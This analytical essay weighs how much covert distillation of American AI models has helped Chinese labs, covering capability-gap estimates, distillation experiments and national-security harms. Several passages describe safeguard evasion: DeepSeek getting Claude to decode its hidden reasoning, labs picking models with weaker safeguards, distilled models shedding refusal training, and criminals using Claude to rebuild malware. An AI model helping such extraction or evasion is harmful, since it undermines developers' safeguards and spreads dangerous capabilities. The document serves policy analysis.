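Analysts who can't run the experiment compare finished models instead and estimate how many months separate the best Chinese ones from the best American ones. The answer depends a great deal on how they define the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since an American model first performed as well as the Chinese one does now, from a forward-looking gap, the time the Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model. The pseudonymous writer calculated both for Kimi K3 in July 2026, within days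 of its announcement.

| Way of measuring Kimi K3's gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Backward, Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward, Epoch Capabilities Index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward, until Moonshot matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6 |
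| Forward, until any Chinese lab does, on the national trend | 11 |

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gives more than half the weight in its index to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks statistically and adjusts for their difficulty. Moonshot itself published results on 35 benchmarks, which included no tests of long-context, biological or cyber skills and hardly any serious mathematics. With such different measures, people could have used the same model in the same week to argue either that China had caught up or that it was nearly a year behind.

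Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also reports that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

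None of these gaps isolates the effect of extraction, as CNAS acknowledges even though it argues for strong action. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical coding tests than on tests of abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if coding skill is easier to extract, but also if Chinese developers had spent their scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for. Kimi K3 fits the pattern. It was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips, but it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

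The timing of capability gains doesn't help much either. scaling01 noticed that the two fastest-improving Chinese labs had raised their Artificial Analysis index scores faster than American labs since some point between August and October 2025, and considered whether large-scale extraction began then. But a follower can improve quickly because it knows which directions have worked, and any lab can practise for the public skills the index covers. Choosing the two fastest improvers can also make the difference look larger. scaling01 lists most of these objections and has little confidence in the estimate.

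### What controlled experiments have found

Researchers have run the with-and-without comparison for several years on models they can train themselves. Early results suggested that imitation transferred little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT imitation data. The models learned ChatGPT's style, and human raters thought their outputs rivalled ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

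Since the 2023 study, extractors have started collecting written-out reasoning as well as finished answers, and they now collect far more text. Lambert's factors imply that Alibaba gathered at least 9,000 times as much text as the study's largest dataset.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training when the student's computing budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough computing power, ordinary training always caught up. A lab that is short of chips and sends its questions to somebody else's finished model fits both conditions well. The result also suggests that distillation mainly saves computing power, and that a lab with plenty of it would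 reach the same performance without distilling. But Busbridge and colleagues studied pre-training, and their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a customer of Claude or GPT never sees, so the threshold they found doesn't apply to today's campaigns.

The best-known results on transferring reasoning ability come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI collected the scores on AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (an easier set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

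| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of their ability on easier mathematics even at a fraction of the size, but lost much more on AIME and the science questions. Epoch AI compared them with undistilled models and estimated that distillation had the same effect as using several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA and several hundred times or more on MATH. It then considered the saving across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens.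 Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation because other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. From this admittedly patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, which would reduce a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it.

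The Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek used as students had a lot of room to improve because they had never had large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. A lab that already has a good reasoning model in 2026 would presumably gain less from the same number of examples.

*The Distillation Game*, a paper from May 2026, comes closer to what an extractor does because its teachers were commercial American models. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, either on questions with bare answers or on questions with the teacher's working.

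| Training data | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Working from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Working from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Working from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Including the working in the training data raised the student's score by about 50 percentage points on the word problems and by between one and five on the harder problems. The larger gain is less impressive than it looks, since Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same small model scores about 78 per cent on GSM8K. Much of what the student learned was probably how to set out an answer, which it could have learned from many sources. Summaries of the working also helped, though less, which matters because American companies now often show customers only summaries.

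*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) reports the closest experiment to the long tasks that labs now care about. A student model could consult a stronger model, whose internals it could not see, while it learned long multi-step tasks. The researchers trained the student on its own attempts, guided by what it had managed with advice, and then tested it alone. It scored 59.8 with the full method. It scored 52.1 when they removed the adviser and trained it on its own unaided successes, and 55.4 when they kept the adviser but trained it to imitate the advised answers.

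The student reached most of its final score on its own. Access to the stronger teacher model added 7.7 points in this setting, and plain copying captured 3.3 of them. The remaining 4.4 points are still a sizeable gain, but a lab would need continuing access to the teacher to get them, because saved answers don't address what the student has just tried. The skills also carried over to two separate sets of programming tasks.

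Anthropic has made the strongest claims. It says its research found that distillation "can deliver significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs harvested. It also says that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. Few outsiders could run such tests with Claude as the teacher, so these claims deserve some weight. But Anthropic didn't publish scores, name the student model or say how many exchanges it used, so readers can't tell whether "significant" means a month's progress or a year's. Anthropic also has a stake in the findings because it wants the government to act.

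### Why informed people disagree about the size

CNAS infers that extraction is useful from the behaviour of the firms doing it. Several technically able firms in a highly competitive market have put real effort into extraction, which "would be a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't useful. CNAS also notes that Chinese researchers talk about dependence, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must break free from their reliance on shortcuts.

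Firms don't usually keep paying for something useless, so their continued extraction suggests that it helps them. How much it helps depends on what they paid. At Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, which is higher than that of the Opus models Alibaba used, 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens would have cost $70 million to $190 million. Alibaba must have paid much less, because input tokens are cheaper than output tokens and some resellers rely on stolen cards and keys. A company can rationally spend a few tens of millions of dollars to save a few weeks. The firms' spending therefore rules out an effect near zero, but it fits a gain of one month about as well as a gain of eight.

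ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, comes closer to providing a comparison. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other firms' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. A well-funded lab that gives up extraction and then falls behind is the sort of evidence CNAS needs. But this is only one firm, and the account rests on a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of a founder explaining a decision to employees. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* also mentions a report that ByteDance acted to avoid angering the White House.

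Lambert's estimate is lower because of how labs now build models. Lambert argues that fine-tuning on extracted answers is only the start, and that developers now get much more of the final performance from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts and can't simply absorb another model's. Extraction mattered more when fine-tuning contributed more to performance. Lambert had already declined to call it a crucial factor in a February essay. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which itself distils other models, goes further. Extracted answers help reinforcement learning get started, but DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a lab can train a reasoning model without any, though the result was somewhat clumsier and took more computing power.

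The growth of reinforcement learning can also support the opposite conclusion. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to it, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If an answer from Claude carries some of what Anthropic gained from that computing, each answer is worth more than it was two years ago. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what a teacher gained from expensive training a student can learn by imitation alone. In competition mathematics, the largest Qwen student came within about seven points of R1 without any reinforcement learning of its own, which suggests that imitation can transfer quite a lot. The November experiment suggests that it transfers less for long tasks.

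Anthropic's September findings also complicate Lambert's account, because several labs used Claude to support the reinforcement learning stage. Alibaba had it help build the practice environments in which Qwen models train. Zhipu had it write tasks, judge answers and implement tests, and Xiaomi generated data for both stages. Lambert has argued that grading by a borrowed model is messy and that labs can't afford the strongest models for it. That was reasonable given the February figures, which showed few grading requests from DeepSeek, but it is harder to defend for Zhipu. Anthropic published nothing on how much using Claude this way helped.

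Others describe extraction as a cheap way to get data. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have doctors, programmers and mathematicians write out solutions. Beren argues that American labs in effect distil human experts, while Chinese labs distil American models because it costs much less. Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology whose author visited most of the leading labs, reports that China has no comparable data industry. One team there tried local data vendors and found their data poor.

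CNAS cites the same lack of a data industry as evidence that Chinese labs depend on extraction. Interconnected concludes that losing access would be a temporary setback, because the data business is low-margin and easy to enter, and somebody will build one when the labs need it. The facts are compatible with both views, and they imply that the dependence lasts about as long as it takes to set up a data business, probably quarters rather than years.

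Interconnected wrongly expected independent start-ups to need extraction far more than labs inside large technology companies, which have their own users' data. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of these larger companies' labs, but by September Anthropic had traced the largest campaign against it to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi.

Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recommended putting the labs on the Entity List but conceded that the size of the transfer was "unclear and disputed". A few commentators also doubt that extraction can ever let a lab match its source. The White House memorandum of April held that models from covert campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and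 points to the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Lambert gives the American example of Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than Opus, the larger model from which Lambert believes Anthropic distilled it.

### DeepSeek's small count

In July 2026 Sokhansanj argued for restraint, citing Anthropic's figure of only 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. Moonshot and MiniMax had made far more, yet DeepSeek's models were among the strongest in China. Sokhansanj suggested that DeepSeek's extraction might therefore be no more than what every AI company does, and that its strength might come from elsewhere. Lambert had read the number the same way in February, predicting a negligible effect on DeepSeek's forthcoming V4 model.

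The premise failed two months later, when Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had made over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times the earlier total, and was recovering Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Sokhansanj had written that the legal case against distillers would look different if they could recover hidden reasoning.

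Part of the argument still holds, because the July traffic came too late to explain the models Sokhansanj was describing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper on V4, dates from June, and no company has published a count of DeepSeek's traffic between February and July. The low count also never covered OpenAI's or Google's models, which the security agencies say DeepSeek distilled as well. DeepSeek's case therefore can't show either that a lab can reach the front rank without extraction or that extraction got DeepSeek there. Sokhansanj's broader conclusion, that nobody knows how much distillation contributes, holds up much better than the example used to illustrate it, because even a count 80 times larger measures traffic rather than the capability transferred.

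### Months of lead

The most useful measure for a government is how many months further ahead American models would be if Chinese labs had never extracted anything. Only a few people have given a figure.

- Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which puts the effect at a little under three to six months.
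- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the present gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese labs couldn't follow the Americans at all.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the gap could grow from three to six months to nine, but it discusses tighter controls on rented chips alongside the crackdown on distillation.

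Besides extraction, ChinaTalk's seven months include ideas from published research, efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, cheaper copies of training environments, and espionage. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) give a similar list in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* and add smuggled chips. Extraction can account for only part of the seven months, so the upper end of Khan's estimate looks high.

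Epoch AI's estimate provides a rough check. If extraction multiplies a lab's effective computing power by *s*, and the effective computing power behind leading models (more chips and better methods together) grows by a factor of *g* each year, then extraction is worth this many months:

months = 12 × ln(s) / ln(g)

With *g* at a round value of ten, a twofold saving is worth 3.6 months and a threefold saving 5.7 months. If *g* is only five, the threefold saving is worth eight months. These are upper estimates because they leave out whatever substitute the lab would have used.

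The same formula can be applied to the whole gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind, although the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power. With *g* at ten, a sixteenfold disadvantage should produce a lag of about 14 months, so something is shortening the lag by nearly eight months. That is close to ChinaTalk's figure, but the match depends on the round number chosen for *g*, and the national ratio may not reflect the computing power individual labs can use.

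This evidence supports an estimate that extraction shortens the American lead in general ability by one to six months, with about three as a reasonable middle. Factual knowledge probably transfers least, since the Shanghai team's model got worse at facts after training on o1's answers. Lambert expects the largest gains when a lab enters a field where Americans are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because a first set of good answers is hardest to find elsewhere in those fields.

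| Type of capability | What researchers have measured | Months of lead lost (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| General ability across many tests | the overall gap, about 4 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index, but not extraction's share of it | 1 to 6 |
| Mathematics and standard coding, where Chinese labs are already strong | large gains in small students on easy problems, a few points on hard ones | 0 to 3 |
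| Long agentic tasks | 7.7 points out of 59.8 in one experiment with a live adviser | 2 to 6 |
| Fields new to the lab, such as research physics | nothing | 3 to 8 |
| Factual knowledge | a fall of about six points in one small experiment | about 0 |
| Biological and cyber skills | Anthropic reports a spillover without figures | no basis for a number |

Every number in the last column is a judgement, and someone who accepts Lambert's account of how labs train would choose the low end throughout. Release dates may eventually narrow the range. Anthropic says its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and some Chinese releases have been delayed since. But the US government tightened access to rented chips in the same months, so it is unclear how much of the delay the defences caused.

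## Judging whether the effect is a strategic threat

If extraction has shortened the American lead by one to six months, American AI companies have probably lost some customers as a result. Extraction threatens the security of the United States only if it lets somebody do harm that they otherwise couldn't, or do it sooner. That depends on which capabilities the Chinese models gained and who uses them.

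US officials have so far judged distillation by how it is done. In July Michael Kratsios wrote on X that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale distillation is unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This standard separates honest developers from dishonest ones, but a company that covertly distilled a model to write better advertisements would violate it without endangering anyone.

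To separate commercial from strategic harm, imagine that the Chinese lab had paid Anthropic in full for every answer and every lost sale. The commercial loss would disappear, and any harm that remained would be strategic. Just Security makes a similar separation when it argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, apart from any interest in protecting companies. A government can look for that remaining harm by asking five questions:

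1. Does extraction weaken the controls on chip exports?
2. Does it help military or surveillance users?
3. Does it spread dangerous capabilities without the teacher model's safeguards?
4. Does it shorten a lead that matters for security?
5. Does it happen with the knowledge of the Chinese state?

Extraction is a strategic threat if the answer to any of the first four questions is yes and the harm would be noticeably smaller without the extraction. Whether a state knew about the extraction affects who is responsible and what diplomacy can achieve, but it can't make harmless extraction dangerous.

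A commercial loss could also become strategic if it left American labs unable to pay for their research. Just Security warns that extraction erodes the economic foundation of American leadership, and Lawfare reports that Anthropic told lawmakers extraction turns American investment into a "massive subsidy" for rivals. Neither Just Security nor Anthropic points to an American lab that has cut its research for this reason, so for now this remains only a possibility.

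### Chip export controls

The chip controls are meant to limit Chinese developers' computing power. Extraction partly gets around them because American computers produce the answers, and CNAS points out that the Chinese lab can then use its own scarce chips for something else. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Once an American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can train on the solution as often as it likes.

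Distillation mostly helps with post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking it would have a nearer-term effect on intermediate releases, while limits on rented computing power would hinder the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A lab also needs chips to use the answers it collects, which is one reason CNAS wants to both keep the chip controls and act against extraction.

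The most direct evidence that extraction makes up for missing chips comes from Zhipu. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4 that month, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. If losing access to American models' answers delayed GLM-5.5, those answers were helping Zhipu build it. But this is one anonymous account, and someone close to a late product may prefer to blame an American obstacle.

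Extraction saves a lab computing power, so it very probably weakens the chip controls, though nobody knows by how much. The same would be true if the lab paid for the answers openly, since it would save just as much computing power.

### Military and police users

There is good evidence that Chinese military units want models from the accused companies. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army published over three years. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system that used a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. The army also asked for DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to work with systems for "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a training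 range for cyber operations that connected to DeepSeek and offered "intelligent penetration".

A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted, but the supplier may have delivered something poor or nothing at all. McFaul and Bresnick write that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. CNAS goes a little further, reporting that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

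Requests that Chinese labs forwarded from their customers to Claude are better evidence of actual use. Besides the probable PLA user who asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage, Anthropic found engineers using DeepSeek to build a system for a Chinese police bureau. The system compared people's movements with police records by national identity number. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from someone handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. In such cases the customer received help directly from Claude, not from a model trained on its outputs.

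Cheung (2026) looked for the same link in dozens of Chinese papers and reported the results in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a review for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Three examples bear directly on that link. Members of a PLA unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 does. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers per question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a text classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media.

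Much of the rest concerns other uses of distillation. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group, for example, shrank security models to fit inside street cameras. Cheung writes that most of the research on public security appears to distil Chinese models. Cheung also cites a paper as an attempt to hide distillation from detectors, but its title and the accompanying note describe a way to plant a backdoor in a model that many participants train together. Three other references appear to be attached to the wrong claims, including the one for the Claude classifier.

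Publication takes one to two years, so the experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung calls the results a floor for current Chinese abilities. That floor is low, because summarising code with a copy of GPT-3.5 is of little use to an army. Cheung concludes that distillation of Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

Extraction also has to make a difference to these users, which is harder to show. A unit that wants translation and document summaries could use an American open-weight model, such as the one OpenAI has published. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. Some of the most effective military AI does not involve chatbots at all. Gupta and Reddie (*The LLM Mirage*, 2026) describe the Ukrainian military's use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running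 on modest hardware. They also describe a Chinese-made dataset for training a system to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

McFaul and Bresnick would reply that, as far as they know, China's most capable models come from its commercial labs, so anything that slows the labs eventually slows the PLA. They make this argument about chips, but it applies equally well to extraction. The military and police almost certainly use these models. Extraction has probably improved what they get, by a small amount for office work and an unknown amount for cyber operations and drone command.

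### Dangerous skills without the safeguards

American labs limit dangerous uses of their models by training them to refuse certain requests and by running checks on their own servers that block requests and close accounts. A student model trained on an American model's answers gets none of the server checks and only as much of the refusal training as its developer chooses to reproduce. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House memorandum of April described this as actors deliberately stripping out security protocols. In most cases the extractor probably doesn't need to strip anything out, because the protections aren't copied with the answers.

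Anthropic claims that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges on other subjects, because general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task. A student that learns to reason better on programming problems can apply that skill to facts it learned in pre-training. This is plausible for hacking, which is close to ordinary programming, but less convincing for biology, which relies more on specialised facts and laboratory practice. Anthropic published no figures for either.

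Anthropic has been fairly restrained about biology elsewhere, where a company trying to frighten Congress could have made the same findings sound more alarming. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to adversary states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presented its misuse cases as evidence of serious dual-use research rather than of "the imminence of biological threats".

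The evidence on cyber skills is stronger because one lab deliberately targeted them. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. They had another American company's best model solve the exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says the researchers gave up on Fable and chose these two models because they judged the models' safeguards weaker than Fable's.

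However, an attacker doesn't need a distilled model. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals also used Claude to steal data from hundreds of companies' systems. The safeguards had not stopped them, but Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts. Nobody can cut off access this way when an attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computers. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, and by March outside developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

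Extraction is therefore likely to put better hacking tools beyond any company's control. This is the strongest of the four possible harms, although confidence in it is only moderate because no outsider has measured how much Zhipu's models improved. The harm would exist even if Zhipu had paid for every answer.

### A lead that matters for security

A shorter lead in writing marketing copy does not affect national security. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber skills of Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic has not released that model to the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distil it. CNAS is worried about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has positioned itself inside American critical infrastructure, and expects better models to make such intrusions faster and harder to detect.

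In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need 8.6 months to match Mythos Preview in general ability. If extraction saves about three months, Moonshot would need closer to a year without it. That would give owners of power grids and telephone networks about three more months to find and repair weaknesses with the help of the best American models, which is a meaningful amount of time only if they use it.

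CNAS argues that the gains from extraction compound, because AI systems are beginning to speed up AI research. Toner told the Senate that many researchers and company heads think such acceleration could lead to a runaway feedback loop. The labs accused of extraction show early signs of this acceleration. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

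Compounding is easy to misunderstand here. If two labs speed up in the same way, a lab that is three months behind stays three months behind. What grows is the difference in ability that those three months represent. If the useful ability of leading models doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's models better by this factor:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every 12 months, a three-month lead makes the leader's models about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every three months, the same lead makes them twice as capable. Gaining a few months through extraction could therefore matter much more in 2027 than it did in 2025. The lead itself would lengthen or shrink only if one lab accelerated more than the other. Labs with more chips seem more likely to do so, since automated researchers also need computing power to run their experiments, so faster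 progress may also help American labs pull away.

Toner also objects that extraction isn't the main reason the lead is short. In the April testimony, Toner said several other factors were "at least as important" and described Chinese scientists and engineers as genuinely innovative. Some of the other factors are illegal. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. In January 2026, a court convicted the former Google employee Linwei Ding of taking secrets about AI chips. Hackers also took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs. Toner does not attribute the OpenAI and Mercor breaches to China, but they show that there are many other ways to get information from American labs and their suppliers.

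Other sources of capability are legitimate. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University, points to DeepSeek's changes to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. These changes make models cheaper to run, and the paper argues that distillation can't transfer such designs wholesale. It also notes that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the company would be unlikely to do if K2.5 were a worthless copy.

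Toner spoke before Anthropic reported Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, so the estimate of extraction's role might be higher today. A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Even so, Toner's argument mostly concerns priorities. If extraction accounts for three months out of seven, it isn't the largest cause, but those three months are still lost. Toner warned the Senate that the government could make two mistakes, moving staff from catching spies to catching distillers and expecting the old lead to return once extraction stopped.

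### What Beijing knows

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the three US security agencies inferred that Beijing knew of the campaigns but presented no direct evidence that the state directed them. In April, Toner had asked whether the companies were coordinating, with or without government help, and urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out. CNAS thought the three campaigns Anthropic described in February were similar enough to be "possibly coordinated", but labs that hire from the same pool of engineers and buy from the same resellers could arrive at similar methods without coordinating.

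CNAS also cites a congressional finding that major resellers route traffic over the networks of two state-linked carriers, China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law requires the carriers to cooperate with the security services, so the state could perhaps read the questions and answers that pass through. That would be espionage, and it would affect the resellers' ordinary customers as much as the labs.

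The first four harms don't depend on the state's role, because a PLA unit can download a published model whether or not anybody in Beijing knew how its developer trained it. Beijing almost certainly knows about the campaigns now and so could stop them, which makes diplomatic pressure more promising. No public evidence shows that Beijing ordered the campaigns. If it had, it would be reasonable to expect them to concentrate on militarily useful skills.

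### Threat inflation and its opposite

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. It can happen without anyone lying, if several parties each choose the more alarming of two reasonable interpretations and their combined estimate ends up well above the truth.

Commercial interest is the most obvious cause, since the companies that supply the evidence would gain if Washington hampered their Chinese competitors. In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic put its claims about cyber skills and the PLA beside its complaint about subsidised rivals, so a reader could easily take both as security matters. The Fudan researchers see the whole campaign as an attempt by companies that spend billions on training to protect their competitive advantage.

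Gupta and Reddie describe how this can happen without any deception. When a government hasn't said exactly what harm it wants to prevent, its security policy tends to drift toward helping domestic industry. In their example, the Commerce Department issued a sweeping framework for chips in January 2025 in the name of security, then announced within four months that it would withdraw it as a burden on business. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponised AI by its effects. A system counts if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of causing such effects, whatever its developer intended. A model that can produce working attacks on unknown software flaws would qualify, unlike one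 that answers questions about late parcels.

Rivalry between the two countries also pushes estimates up. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American beliefs about Chinese theft shape policy "whether fully substantiated or not", and warns that security narratives may become "tools of exclusion". A State Department cable sent in April provides some support for this. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that the cable told diplomats to warn other countries about distilled models and to "lay the groundwork" for possible follow-up. The department sent it more than four months before the security agencies published their account.

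The Chinese scholars have interests too, and their view matches their government's. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The scholars' examples of Chinese innovation and American double standards are easy to check and mostly sound. Their claim about motive may well be partly right, but it doesn't settle whether the threat is real, because American officials could want to contain China and also be correct that the PLA uses models trained on Claude's answers.

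Secrecy makes errors harder to correct, because a figure that outsiders can't check can look better supported each time someone repeats it. Toner's testimony, the CNAS report and the Fudan article all cite 16 million exchanges, but all three take the number from Anthropic.

Other factors lower estimates. Much extraction goes undetected. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about what they do detect, since an announcement would show customers that fraudsters got in and show extractors which of their methods failed. Google has described a campaign without naming the company behind it. Toner heard in private conversations that company lawyers advise limiting information sharing with competitors for fear of antitrust liability. Chinese labs have reason to hide what they gained, and Cheung adds that an admission would embarrass a government that promotes technological self-reliance. American officials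 may also play down the problem when they want a trade deal.

Undetected traffic mainly affects estimates of volume, while commercial interest and rivalry mainly affect claims about how much the traffic matters. The volume of extraction is therefore probably higher than the published figures, and the claims about its consequences are probably somewhat too strong.

It helps to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. The White House admitted in April that distilled copies lack the full performance of the originals. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't quantify the labs' gains. Cheung, warning about military distillation, said its role was not decisive. All three want stronger action against extraction, and their admissions suggest that the effect is real but limited.

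### One campaign, two judgements

Suppose a Chinese lab uses 5,000 fake accounts to collect two million answers from Claude, trains its next model on them and publishes the weights. Whether this is a strategic threat depends heavily on what the lab asked. Zhipu, for example, pursued hacking skills, whereas the US agencies reported that Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and its ability to carry out multi-step tasks.

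| Question | The answers teach hacking | The answers teach customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Does it weaken chip controls? | Yes: the lab avoids costly attempts at very hard problems | Barely: the lab could collect similar dialogue from its own customers |
| Does it help military or police users? | Yes: units have already asked for models that assist cyber attacks | Hardly: a polite chatbot adds nothing to their work |
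| Does it spread dangerous skills? | Yes: anyone can run the published model and nobody can switch it off | No, unless the answers also improve general reasoning |
| Does it shorten a lead that matters? | Yes: defenders have less time to repair weaknesses | No: a lead in customer service has no security value |
| Does the state know? | Likely, and it could choose to use the result | Likely, but with little consequence |

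Anthropic suffers the same fraud and loses a similar amount of business in both cases. If the lab had paid for everything, the customer-service campaign would be an ordinary purchase, but the hacking campaign would still alarm the people who defend American networks. A government could reasonably treat the hacking campaign as a security problem and leave the other to the courts.

Most real campaigns mix the two, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to which kind dominates. DeepSeek says it passed R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models with 800,000 examples. If 200,000 of the two million answers dealt with hacking, they would make up only a tenth of the campaign but could still improve the student model a good deal. The government should therefore judge the campaign by its most dangerous part.

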